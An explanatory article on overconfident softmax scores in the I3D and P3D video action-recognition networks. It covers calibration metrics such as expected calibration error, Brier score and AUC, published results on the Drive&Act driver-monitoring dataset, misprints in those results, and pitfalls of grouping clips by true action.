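# Overconfident softmax scores in action-recognition networks and what they mean for safety-critical perception

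## What does a softmax confidence claim, and how is the claim tested?

Action recognition assigns a short video clip to one of a fixed list of human actions. Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube clips, covers 400 actions, from drinking and laughing to mowing a lawn. Drive&Act, a dataset of people filmed inside a car cabin, covers 34, including eating, reading a magazine and taking a laptop out of a backpack. Recognizing actions in a car matters for safety because a driver absorbed in a magazine may need a warning, or more time, before taking back control of the car.

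An action-recognition network returns an action and a score between 0 and 1. Most people read the score as the chance that the action is right, so "eating, 0.97" should be wrong about three times in a hundred. In *Uncertainty-sensitive Activity Recognition*, Roitberg, Haurilet and colleagues (2021) tested that reading on two widely used video networks, I3D and P3D, in what they describe as the first such test for video. The group then studied driver footage in a longer paper, *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (Roitberg, Peng and colleagues, 2022). In both studies, the scores were much higher than the share of right answers. Judging how serious that is requires knowing how the score is computed and what would make it correct.

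### Two networks that filter space and time

I3D and P3D are convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters or kernels, across its input, computes a weighted sum at every position, and passes the results to the next layer. Filters for photographs have a height and a width, but filters for video must also span time, and I3D and P3D do this differently.

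Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, built I3D (Inflated 3D ConvNet) by adding a time dimension to the filters of Inception-v1, an existing image network. A 3×3 filter becomes a 3×3×3 filter, which covers three positions each in height, width and time. To reuse what the image network had learned, they copied each filter's weights along the time axis and divided them by the number of copies, so that a video of one repeated photograph produces the same response as the photograph. Roitberg and colleagues give the depth of I3D as 27 layers. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which describes Inception-v1, counts 22 layers with parameters and 27 with pooling, so Roitberg and colleagues' figure probably includes pooling layers, which summarise their inputs without using weights.

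In *Learning Spatio-Temporal Representation with Pseudo-3D Residual Networks*, Qiu, Yao and Mei (2017) built P3D, or Pseudo-3D ResNet, by replacing each 3×3×3 filter with a 3×3×1 filter that works within a frame and a 1×1×3 filter that works across frames. (They write time first, as 1×3×3 and 3×1×1.) For one input and one output channel, the pair has 9 + 3 = 12 weights instead of 27, which allows a much deeper network. P3D follows the design of a 152-layer image network with shortcut connections between layers. Roitberg and colleagues report P3D's depth as 152, but Qiu and colleagues list their finished version at 199. They tried the spatial and temporal filters in series, in parallel, and in a mixture of the two, and got the best accuracy by alternating all three arrangements through the network.

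### From a clip to a confidence

Both networks in the driver study take 64 consecutive frames, which is 2.56 seconds of video at the 25 frames per second that Carreira and Zisserman used. The test procedure uses the middle 64 frames of a longer recording and repeats the last frame of a shorter one until there are 64.

In their configuration, each frame measures 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a clip enters I3D as about 9.6 million numbers. The layers reduce these to a coarse grid with 8 positions in time and 7×7 in space. An average-pooling layer then removes the spatial grid, and a last layer computes one score per action at each remaining time position. Averaging these scores over time gives one final score per action, called a logit. Drive&Act has 34 actions, so there are 34 logits, and each can be any real number, including negative ones.

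Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

softmax(z)ₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A network choosing among three actions might produce logits of 6 for eating, 3 for drinking and 1 for reading. Their exponentials are 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 426.2. Dividing each by this sum gives softmax values of 0.9465, 0.0471 and 0.0064. The network predicts "eating", and its confidence is the largest softmax value, 0.9465.

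The confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so (−4, −7, −9) gives exactly the same 0.9465. It therefore reflects how far eating led the other listed actions, not whether the evidence for eating was strong or weak in absolute terms. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, doubling them to (12, 6, 2) raises the confidence to 0.9975 without changing the order of the actions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute softmax's frequent high-confidence predictions to the fast growth of the exponential. This sensitivity to the scale of the logits also makes a correction possible, since dividing them all by a suitable number (temperature scaling) lowers the confidence.

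### Why summing to 1 is not enough

The softmax formula turns any logits into positive values that sum to 1, so its outputs look like probabilities even when the network's weights are random. The confidence will match the chance that the prediction is correct only if something in the training makes it match.

Training uses clips whose action is known. Each clip has a one-hot label, with a 1 for the true action and a 0 for each of the others. The cross-entropy loss compares the softmax values with this label. For a one-hot label, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value for the true action. In the example above, the loss is 0.055 if the person really was eating, 3.055 if they were drinking, and 5.055 if they were reading. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training clips.

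There is a good theoretical reason to expect training with this loss to produce probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recall the standard result that the expected loss is lowest if and only if the outputs equal the true conditional distribution. If 70% of all clips that look a certain way show eating and 30% show someone preparing food, the outputs 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest expected loss. But this result concerns the average over all possible clips, and a finite training set seldom holds the same clip twice with different labels. Each training clip has one label, and the loss on that clip keeps falling as the score for that label rises to 1. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that choose among written options, rightly notes that the objective rewards accurate probabilities but does not guarantee that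 the trained network will produce them.

Roitberg and colleagues call the softmax values of I3D and P3D pseudo-probabilities, though softmax values can sometimes be probabilities. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer image network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a more accurate 110-layer network was far too confident on the same images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some families of newer image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. All of these networks end in a softmax, so each network has to be tested to find out whether its outputs can be read as probabilities.

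### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The property to measure is calibration. Guo and colleagues define a perfectly calibrated network as one for which

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. Brom stresses that this is a statement about groups of predictions. It cannot be true or false of a single clip, because the prediction for that clip is either right or wrong. A confidence of 0.7 will differ from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) by either 0.3 or 0.7, however good the network is.

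The definition covers only the action the network picked, so it is known as top-label calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the value for each action to be correct taken by itself, while full calibration requires the whole list of values to be correct jointly. Lane notes that the stricter versions can matter for safety, where the right response may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. For example, a car might reasonably react to a 15% chance that the driver is asleep even when "sitting still" has the top score. The I3D and P3D studies measured only top-label calibration with their main metric, so they provide little evidence about whether a runner-up score like that 15% is reliable.

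Confidence is a continuous number, and hardly any two clips share the same value, so researchers usually sort the clips into bins by confidence. Roitberg and colleagues use ten bins, from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. They plot the results as a reliability diagram, in which the height of each bar is the share of clips in that bin that the network classified correctly. In a calibrated network, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A bar below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and a bar above it indicates underconfidence. One sentence in the driver study mistakenly links values above the diagonal to overconfident models, but the next paragraph correctly describes the over-optimistic scores of I3D and P3D as lying below it.

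Guo and colleagues point out that a reliability diagram does not show how many clips each bar represents. A large gap may rest on only three clips. Lane recommends plotting each bin at the mean confidence of its clips, because the bin's centre can mislead when their scores fall mostly to one side. The difference between the two positions is not negligible for networks whose scores cluster near 1.

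### Expected calibration error and its companions

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin b it takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence, then averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the clips:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of clips in the bin and N the number in all. With ten clips the sum might look like this:

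| Bin | Clips | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.176 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.176 + 0.010 = 0.186, or 18.6%. Nearly all of it comes from the top bin.

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not show whether a bin is overconfident or underconfident. In the table both bins are overconfident, and the ECE equals the difference between average confidence (0.886) and overall accuracy (0.70). If both of the clips at 0.55 had been right, the lower bin would be underconfident by 0.45. The ECE would rise to 0.266, but the plain difference would shrink to 0.086 because the two bins' errors would partly cancel. A high ECE is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but identifying it as overconfidence requires the diagram or a signed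 version of the measure. When the worst bin matters more than the average, another option is the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap (0.22 in the table). Lane considers it perhaps the most suitable choice for safety-critical uses but warns that with small test sets it depends heavily on where the bin edges fall.

Roitberg and colleagues report two further measures that need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the softmax values and the one-hot label, averaged over clips. In the normalised form they use, the three-action example scores 0.003 if the person was eating and 0.902 if they were drinking. Negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss computed on test clips. Both are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Neither measures calibration alone. With two actions on the list, a network that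 is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but still has a Brier score of 0.16, because it is wrong 20% of the time. A single clip can also greatly raise the negative log-likelihood, because the loss is very large when the network gives the labelled action a value near zero, even if the label is wrong.

Brier scores are also not always directly comparable across papers, because the formulas differ. Roitberg and colleagues halve the sum of squared errors, whereas the formula in Lane's review divides it by the number of classes. With 34 actions, the second formula gives a score 17 times smaller for the same predictions.

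### Ranking is a separate matter

A softmax score can be inaccurate as a probability and still be very useful for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Suppose a network classifies four clips, getting two right with confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 and two wrong with confidences of 0.97 and 0.96. A cut-off at 0.975 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, yet the average confidence is 0.975 and the accuracy is only 0.5. All four clips fall into one bin, so the ECE is the difference, 0.475.

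The standard measure of ranking is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For detecting errors, the positive cases are the correct predictions and the negative cases are the wrong ones. Guessing gives 50%, and the four clips above give 100%. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a paper on language models, shows algebraically that any strictly increasing change to a score leaves its AUC unchanged but can change its Brier score. For example, mapping 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.96 to 0.1 keeps the order, so the AUC stays the same.

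Conversely, a calibrated network can be useless. If 30% of all clips show a driver sitting still, a network that outputs "sitting still, 0.30" for every clip is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 50% because every clip gets the same score. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the general point that a model far from the true classifier can still be calibrated.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well softmax confidence separates image classifiers' right answers from their wrong ones, and how high it is on the wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the AUC for this separation was 93%, but the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the AUC was 87% and the wrong answers averaged 66% confidence. They concluded that softmax values are misleading as direct measures of confidence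 but work well for detecting errors.

The figure of 80% does not by itself show that the scores are inflated. A network that was right on 95% of images and gave every answer a confidence of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence on wrong answers would also be 95%. High confidence on wrong answers may be dangerous in a safety system whatever its cause, but showing that the scores are inflated requires comparing them with accuracy at the same confidence. The same applies to the many errors I3D and P3D make at scores close to 1.

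Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the score is used. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUC, which measures ranking, because the confidence signals it studies have no meaningful numeric scale. Good ranking may be enough if the cut-off can be tuned on representative clips. But someone who writes "act if confidence exceeds 0.95" into a specification, and expects to be right 95% of the time, is relying on calibration.

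### Where ECE misleads

Both studies of I3D and P3D use ECE as their main measure, so its faults affect their results. Lane lists seven faults, and those most relevant to video networks concern the bins and the number of clips.

Opposite errors inside a bin can cancel. For example, suppose a network classifies ten clips at a confidence of 0.61, all correctly, and ten at 0.69, three of them correctly. With ten equal-width bins, all twenty clips fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where the mean confidence is 0.65 and the accuracy is also 0.65 (13 out of 20), so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups separate, each has a gap of 0.39 between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE is 0.39. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also notes that opposite errors can be concealed this way. For overconfident networks, the top bin is the natural concern. When most clips score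 above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put most of the test set into that bin, grouping a clip at 0.91 with one at 0.999. Bins that each hold the same number of clips would divide this group, and according to Lane they also give less biased estimates.

Narrower bins do not help when the errors that cancel occur at the same confidence. Suppose a network scores 0.8 on equal numbers of daytime and night-time clips, and is right on 95% of the daytime clips and 65% of the night-time ones. It is calibrated by the formal definition, even though its night-time scores are 15 percentage points too high. Lane describes variants of ECE that expose such cases by also grouping clips by their visual features, but they require access to those features and leave fewer clips in each group.

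The gap between confidence and accuracy is less reliable in small bins. The lower bin in the table has two clips at 0.55, so its accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and its gap can only be 0.55, 0.05 or 0.45. The observed gap of 0.05 was the smallest possible, but even a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected gap of about 0.27 in that bin. This is why ECE is biased upwards when bins hold few clips, and why adding bins to a fixed test set tends to raise it. The top bin is also small, but it is more informative because a calibrated network at 0.97 would get six or fewer out of eight clips right only about 2% of the time.

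Smaller calibration errors take more clips to detect. Lane cites simulations, fitted to real classifiers, in which even the better binned estimators needed at least 500 samples to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%. The number of bins is partly a matter of convention. Roitberg and colleagues use 10 and Brom uses 15, while in one cross-validation that Lane reports, the best number for 5,000 data points was 14.

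Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no method can estimate the squared form of the unbinned calibration error with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data, however large the test set is. This is because the classifier's accuracy could in principle jump up and down between neighbouring confidence values faster than any sample can resolve. Their alternative, which uses no bins, sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each one's error by that of its neighbour, and averages the products. The result is close to the true value as long as accuracy does not vary too wildly with confidence, which they consider a mild assumption for ordinary classifiers.

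The calibration errors of I3D and P3D on the driver test clips, about 16% and 21%, are large enough to detect with several hundred clips, and cancellation inside bins would have made them look smaller than they are. A difference of one or two percentage points between two networks is much less reliable, and so is any figure for a single action with a few dozen test clips.

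## How overconfident were I3D and P3D when measured?

In their 2021 benchmark, Roitberg and colleagues reported an expected calibration error of 15.97% for I3D and 21.09% for P3D on test clips from Drive&Act. On HMDB-51, a more general collection of human actions, I3D's error was 20.11%. In the 2022 driver study, Roitberg and colleagues add that the error was almost always overconfidence. These first measurements are now several years old, and some of the published numbers are easy to misread or clearly misprinted.

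### The clips and the test procedure

Drive&Act contains 12 hours of video of 15 people in a driving simulator, eating, reading, working on laptops and putting on jackets during manual and automated driving. Roitberg (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Models for Deep Learning-based Human Activity Recognition*, expects changes in lighting and in how the activities look to cause new difficulties in real cars.

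The 34 activities are unevenly represented, with 2,797 examples of sitting still but only 19 of taking a laptop out of a backpack. Roitberg and colleagues therefore also report separate results for the 17 most frequent activities, which they call common, and the 17 least frequent, which they call rare. Calibration was much worse on the rare activities.

The test procedure uses clips from ten drivers for training, two for validation (a held-out set for tuning) and three for testing, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Decision-Level Fusion for Multimodal Driver Behaviour Understanding* (Roitberg, Seibold and colleagues, 2022). No driver appears in more than one of these sets. The procedure divides the drivers in three different ways, called splits, and the published figures are averages over the three.

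The 51 actions in HMDB-51, such as laughing and playing football, are more distinct than opening and closing a bottle. Roitberg and colleagues describe its clips as YouTube video. The dataset has three splits, each with 70 training clips and 30 test clips per action, so each split has 1,530 test clips. HMDB-51 has no validation set, so Roitberg and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the training clips for validation.

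### The size of the error

With ten confidence bins and no correction of the scores, the results were as follows. Lower is better in every column.

| Network and dataset | Validation ECE | Test ECE | Test Brier score | Test negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Drive&Act | 11.72% | 15.97% | 0.19 | 1.56 |
| P3D, Drive&Act | 17.89% | 21.09% | 0.34 | 2.12 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 10.29% | 20.11% | not reported | 1.97 |

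The driver study repeats the Drive&Act calibration errors from the earlier benchmark and adds the Brier scores, so the two papers do not provide two independent measurements. Roitberg's thesis also repeats the calibration errors.

I3D's calibration was worse on HMDB-51 than on Drive&Act, although HMDB-51 has equal numbers of clips per action and more distinct actions. These networks can therefore have large calibration errors even without unequal class sizes or the restricted view inside a car.

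In all three rows the error is larger on test clips than on validation clips, and on HMDB-51 it nearly doubles. The doubling likely occurs because the validation clips are a random sample of the training material, so they resemble the remaining training clips more closely than the official test clips do. Someone who had checked I3D only on those validation clips would have expected an error of about 10%, but its error on the test clips was 20%.

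### Accuracy per activity and accuracy per clip

The driver study reports a test accuracy of 63.09% for I3D. This can't be added to the ECE of 15.97% to estimate I3D's average confidence, because the two figures are averaged differently. The ECE weights every clip equally, while the accuracy appears to be a mean over activities, in which the 19 laptop clips count for as much as the 2,797 clips of sitting still.

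The driver study's table supports this reading. I3D's accuracy was 48.68% on rare activities and 77.50% on common ones, and 63.09% is exactly halfway between the two, even though common activities supply the great majority of the clips. The fusion study, in which Roitberg and colleagues combined several cameras, removes most of the remaining doubt. It lists 63.09% as I3D's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the 34 activities, and 77.80% as the share of all clips that I3D classified correctly. The two papers' balanced accuracies match to two decimal places for seven camera streams, so both almost certainly used the same trained networks.

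Accuracy on Drive&Act is normally averaged over activities. *Spatial-Temporal Perception with Causal Inference for Naturalistic Driving Action Recognition* (2025) names this per-class mean as the dataset's primary official measure and lists another I3D-based method at 62.02% per class and 76.91% per clip. P3D's published test accuracy of 46.62% is probably also a per-class mean, but it has no accompanying per-clip figure.

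I3D classified 77.80% of clips correctly and had an ECE of 15.97%. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so I3D's average confidence was at most about 94%. The average reaches this limit when no bin is underconfident. Since I3D was generally overconfident, its average was probably close to 94%.

I3D's error of 16 points is also large relative to the maximum possible. Confidence cannot go above 100%, so a network that is right on 77.8% of clips can be overconfident by at most 22.2 points on average, and I3D's error was more than 70% of that.

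I3D's negative log-likelihood of 1.56 must come almost entirely from the 22.2% of clips it got wrong, because a right answer with a score near 1 has a loss near 0. Spread over those clips alone, the loss is about 7 per clip, which corresponds to a softmax value of roughly 0.001 for the true action. Yet the fusion study also reports that the true action was among I3D's five highest-scoring actions for 94.63% of clips, so I3D ranked it between second and fifth in about three-quarters of its errors. The order of the runners-up was quite informative, but a system that used only their softmax values would usually have received numbers close to zero.

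### Where the scores fall

Roitberg and colleagues plot the distribution of P3D's scores on validation clips from Drive&Act. Most clips scored above 90%, while accuracy was much lower, so the top bin largely determines the ECE.

Their reliability diagrams, also for one validation split, show most bars below the diagonal for both networks. Roitberg reports an ECE of 11.61% for the I3D diagram and 17.90% for the P3D diagram. These are almost the same as the averages over three splits, so the diagrams are fairly typical of those splits, at least on validation clips.

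The one exception to the overconfidence was at low scores. In the diagrams for all activities and for common activities, a bar near the low end rises above the diagonal, so these predictions were right more often than their scores implied. On rare activities the scores were too high throughout. Very few clips had low scores, so the exception hardly affects the ECE and the height of that bar is uncertain. If the effect is real, it is an error on the cautious side, because a system that rejected every low score would discard some correct answers.

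The driver study also plots I3D's confidence over a single driving session, and the curve stays above 95% throughout. Roitberg and colleagues call this strong overconfidence because average accuracy on Drive&Act is clearly lower. However, the curve shows the median over a sliding one-minute window, so up to half of the scores in any window could have been lower. The researchers also compare the curve with accuracy on the whole dataset and do not report accuracy for that session.

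Beside the curve are two clips, one classified correctly with a score of 99.9% and one classified incorrectly with a score of 96.7%. A person looking at the two scores would have little reason to distrust either prediction, though one wrong answer at such a high score does not prove miscalibration.

### Cameras and sensors

Drive&Act recorded every activity with six synchronized cameras. Five record near-infrared light, which does not depend on daylight in the cabin. The sixth, a Kinect, records infrared, colour and depth (the distance to each point in the scene). Roitberg and colleagues trained a separate I3D for each of the eight resulting video streams. The front top infrared camera, the standard choice on this dataset, produced the 15.97% above, which is rounded to 15.98% in the table of cameras.

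The next table lists the calibration errors from the driver study and the per-clip accuracies from the fusion study. Its last column adds the two to give the highest average confidence consistent with them.

| Video stream | Accuracy per activity | Accuracy per clip | Test ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left top, infrared | 61.87% | 76.84% | 15.16% | 92.0% |
| Kinect, colour | 62.70% | 74.80% | 15.56% | 90.4% |
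| Kinect, infrared | 65.05% | 78.59% | 15.67% | 94.3% |
| Front top, infrared | 63.09% | 77.80% | 15.98% | 93.8% |
| Right top, infrared | 59.92% | 73.69% | 18.23% | 91.9% |
| Kinect, depth | 59.83% | 71.73% | 18.94% | 90.7% |
| Back, infrared | 53.42% | not reported | 22.14% | not known |
| Face, infrared | 42.32% | 55.74% | 23.50% | 79.2% |

The driver study calls the camera stream with a per-class accuracy of 61.87% "left top", but the fusion study describes it as a ceiling camera with a back view. The table uses the driver study's name and matches the two papers' rows by accuracy.

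The four best-calibrated streams have calibration errors within one percentage point of each other, too close to rank. The camera pointed at the face has the lowest accuracy and the highest calibration error, and the back camera is second worst on both. Most of the 34 activities involve hands and objects, which a close view of the face largely misses.

I3D's scores fell on the harder view, but not by as much as its accuracy. Accuracy was 22 points lower with the face camera than with the front top camera. If average confidence was near its limit for both cameras, it fell by only about 15 points, and the calibration error grew by the difference. This matters for driver monitoring because, as Roitberg and colleagues note, systems developed for manual driving often focus on the face to judge whether the driver is watching the road. A carmaker that reused such a camera to recognize activities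 would get the least accurate predictions and the most inflated scores.

In the fusion study, combining cameras by multiplying the softmax values of all eight streams raised accuracy to 83.52% per clip. The study did not measure calibration, and multiplication could well make the scores more extreme. If two cameras each give eating 0.9 and drinking 0.1, the product, rescaled to sum to 1, gives eating 0.988. That score would be reasonable if the cameras made independent errors, but they film the same person at the same moment, and their networks were trained on the same drivers.

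### Misprints in the tables

In the driver study, the table of cameras gives an ECE of 80.45% for the Kinect's infrared stream on validation clips of common activities. The decimal point is almost certainly misplaced, though Roitberg and colleagues repeat the number in their text as an example of how much calibration varies between sensors.

The Brier score in the same row rules it out. For each clip, the Brier score adds up several squared terms, including the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Roitberg and colleagues halve that sum, so the average squared gap can be at most twice their Brier score. The score here is 0.12, so the average squared gap is at most 0.24, and the ECE is at most the square root of that, about 49%.

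Moving the decimal point in 80.45% one place to the left gives 8.045%, which fits the neighbouring figures well. For the front top camera, the validation errors were 10.22% on common activities, 31.48% on rare ones and 11.72% on all activities. The last figure is what a mixture of about 93% common and 7% rare clips would produce. Applying the same mixture to 8.045% and the Kinect's 29.65% for rare activities gives 9.56%, close to the published 9.51% for all activities. The number directly below 80.45% in the table, 49.95% after temperature scaling, also seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

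Other slips are less serious:

- The text of both papers gives P3D's test ECE as 21.2%, while their tables have 21.09%.
- I3D's negative log-likelihood on validation clips from the front top camera is 1.10 in the main table and 0.90 in the table of cameras. The figure for common activities alone is 0.90, so 1.10 is probably correct.
- For the back camera, the validation figure for all activities, 4.42, is identical to the one for rare activities, although common activities have 1.58. A mixture dominated by common clips should come out below 2.
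- The Kinect's colour stream has a validation ECE of 8.99% for all activities, lower than for common (9.80%) or rare ones (28.00%). This is possible if opposite errors cancel when the clips share bins, but a misprint seems more likely.

None of these affects the main test results, but they are a good reason to check any cell against its neighbours before relying on it.

### How far the measurements reach

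The evidence comes from one research group, two networks and two datasets. The group measured P3D's calibration only on Drive&Act and only with the front top camera. None of these studies tested a system in a working car.

Thousands of clips from three test drivers also carry less information than thousands of clips from different people, because clips of the same driver resemble one another. *Quantized Distillation* (2023) retrained I3D on shorter Drive&Act clips, and its per-class test accuracy varied with the choice of drivers, from 60.98% to 64.93% to 53.09% on the three splits. Calibration may vary as much, but Roitberg and colleagues report only averages for the test clips. Calibration errors of 16% and 21% are too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of drivers, though the five-point difference between I3D and P3D is less certain.

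The two studies report ECE, Brier scores and negative log-likelihood but not AUC, which would measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. We therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether a suitable confidence cut-off would have caught most of I3D's errors.

Later work on other video networks suggests that errors this large are not inevitable. *EV9V* (2026) tested classifiers that identify the view shown in a heart ultrasound video. Two established video networks had average confidences of 96.6% and 94.9% against accuracies of 94.41% and 94.22%, so they were overconfident by about 2 points and less than 1 point, respectively. These gaps are small partly because a network with 94% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 6 points. Even so, both gaps were less than half of the maximum possible, compared with more than 70% for I3D on Drive&Act.

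*Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition* (2021) reports an ECE of about 3% on known actions for a network trained to estimate the evidence for each action instead of using a softmax. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) measured ECE on videos of kitchen work and people handling objects. Calibration improved when a network was trained, through distillation, to imitate a group of networks that also used other kinds of input.

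Recent comparisons on Drive&Act have concentrated on accuracy. *Mixture-of-Modality-Experts with Holistic Token Learning for Fine-Grained Multimodal Visual Analytics* (2026) and *Spatial-Temporal Perception with Causal Inference for Naturalistic Driving Action Recognition* both rank networks by per-class and per-clip accuracy. In the 2025 comparison, UniFormerV2, a newer network, classified 76.71% of clips correctly from colour video alone, slightly below I3D's 77.80% on infrared. UniFormerV2 therefore has about as much room for overconfidence on this dataset as I3D had, and its low error on heart ultrasound does not guarantee that its scores can be trusted in a car.

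## Is confidence least reliable for rare actions?

Roitberg and colleagues conclude that I3D's confidence is less reliable for activities with few training examples. Before any correction, I3D's test ECE was 43.32% on the rarer half of the Drive&Act activities and 13.38% on the more common half, while P3D's was 37.25% and 19.39%. But these comparisons appear to group clips by the action that actually took place, whereas calibration is about how often predictions made with a given confidence are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated network could look much worse on rare actions when its clips are grouped this way.

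### Common and rare actions in I3D's results

The next table shows I3D's results for the five most common and the five rarest activities. Recall is the share of an activity's clips that the network recognised.

| Activity | Clips in dataset | Recall | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 2,797 | 95.10% | 97.96% | 2.86% |
| Eating | 877 | 86.42% | 93.26% | 9.33% |
| Fetching an object | 756 | 76.03% | 93.77% | 18.28% |
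| Placing an object | 688 | 66.77% | 93.03% | 26.25% |
| Reading a magazine | 661 | 92.93% | 98.58% | 6.09% |
| Closing door from inside | 30 | 92.31% | 98.51% | 8.22% |
| Opening backpack | 27 | 0% | 98.82% | 98.82% |
| Putting laptop into backpack | 26 | 16.67% | 92.67% | 76.00% |
| Closing door from outside | 22 | 81.82% | 93.55% | 20.97% |
| Taking laptop from backpack | 19 | 0% | 85.25% | 85.25% |

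Average recall falls from 83.5% on the five common activities to 38.2% on the five rare ones, while average confidence falls only from 95.3% to 93.8%. I3D misclassified every clip of someone opening a backpack, yet its mean confidence on those clips was higher than on clips of sitting still.

Other factors matter besides rarity. I3D recognised closing the door from inside, which has 30 clips in the dataset, far more often than placing an object, which has 688. Roitberg and colleagues find the worst results where an activity is both rare and easily confused with another, as with opening a backpack and taking a laptop out of one.

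Rare activities also account for only a minority of I3D's overall calibration error. The negative log-likelihood, a plain average over clips, was 1.27 for common activities, 4.54 for rare ones and 1.56 for all of them, which implies that about 9% of the test clips showed rare activities. At that share, rare clips contribute roughly 4 of the 16 percentage points in I3D's ECE.

### Sorting clips by what really happened

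Suppose a network labels 100 clips "fetching an object" with a confidence of 0.95. In 95 of them the person is fetching an object, and in the other five they are opening a backpack. The network is perfectly calibrated on these clips, because 95% of its predictions are right.

When the same clips are sorted by true action, the 95 fetching clips have an accuracy of 100% at a confidence of 95%, so they look slightly underconfident. The five backpack clips have an accuracy of 0% at the same confidence, which gives them an ECE of 95%. That is close to I3D's figure for opening a backpack, even though the network in the example has no calibration error.

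The per-class table groups clips by their true action. In their earlier benchmark, Roitberg and colleagues describe its accuracy column as the accuracy for samples belonging to each class. But the true action is unknown when the network produces a score. Selecting the backpack clips afterwards puts the network's mistakes on them in one row and leaves out the correct predictions for clips of other actions that had the same score.

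Judging forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes can make a biased forecast look better than an ideal one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 numerical outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with one that was always 2.5 too high. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the biased one 2.51. When they kept only outcomes above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%, the biased forecast had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. They recommend sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Similarly, a network that answered "opening backpack, 0.99" to every clip would score almost perfectly on clips of that action and be useless on all others.

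The published figures are still evidence of real overconfidence. Over a whole test set, a calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so overconfidence on rare actions must be balanced by underconfidence on common ones. If I3D were calibrated and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 43 points on the rare 9% of clips, it would have to be underconfident by about 4 points on the common clips. Instead, the ECE on the common clips was 13.38%, mostly from overconfidence, which sorting a calibrated network's clips by true action could not produce.

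When Roitberg and colleagues corrected the scores, the results moved closer to the pattern in the example. Scores for sitting still and eating became slightly underconfident, while those for the backpack activities remained highly overconfident.

I3D therefore often misses rare actions without any useful drop in confidence, but we cannot conclude that a 0.95 prediction of "opening backpack" deserves less trust than a 0.95 prediction of "eating".

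### Sorting clips by what the network predicted

Settling that question requires collecting all the clips that the network labelled "opening backpack" at about 0.95 and counting how many are right. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, turn this into a formal condition:

P(correct | predicted action = a, confidence = p) = p, for every a and p.

The term "top-label calibration" is used for two conditions. The stricter one requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each action the network predicts. Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) tests the weaker one, which ignores which action was predicted.

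Calibration error measured over all predictions can differ greatly from the error for each predicted class. Suppose a model diagnoses half of its patients with disease 1 and the other half with disease 2, always with a confidence of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second 100% of the time. Average accuracy is 60%, so the ordinary calibration error is zero, even though the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points when it predicts disease 1 and underconfident by 40 when it predicts disease 2.

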